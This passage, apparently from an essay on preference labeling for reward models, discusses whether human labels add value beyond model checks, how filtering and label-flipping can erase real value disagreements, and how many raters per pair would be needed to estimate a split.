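Each group of labels came from a different part of the data, and the parts differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people better information and tools. Human labels therefore seem to help here mainly through comprehension, and models with the same tools may be able to provide much of that benefit.

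The two projects mainly show how to find errors, and the same methods can miss disagreements over values. In the large-scale stage, Liu and colleagues kept a pair with no further checks if their best reward model gave its existing label a probability above 50%. But *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models are about as confident on pairs that divide people as on pairs where people agree, so a contested pair can pass through with one side's preference as its label. In an experimental version, Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of millions of rejected pairs and added them to the training data, which raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing a label makes sense when the original was a mistake, but when people disagree about values, it replaces one side's preference with the other's.

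A developer could have models with tools do most factual and instruction checks, and have people check a sample along with the cases where the models disagree. The user is usually the best person to ask about taste. Value tradeoffs need many people to judge each pair, because one label on each of 1,000 pairs gives almost no information about how people divide on any of them. With 100 people per pair, a developer could estimate a 60–40 split to within about 10 percentage points. Those people should include the ones the answer affects, and each should judge more than one pair so that the developer can learn how much they care as well as which side they take.
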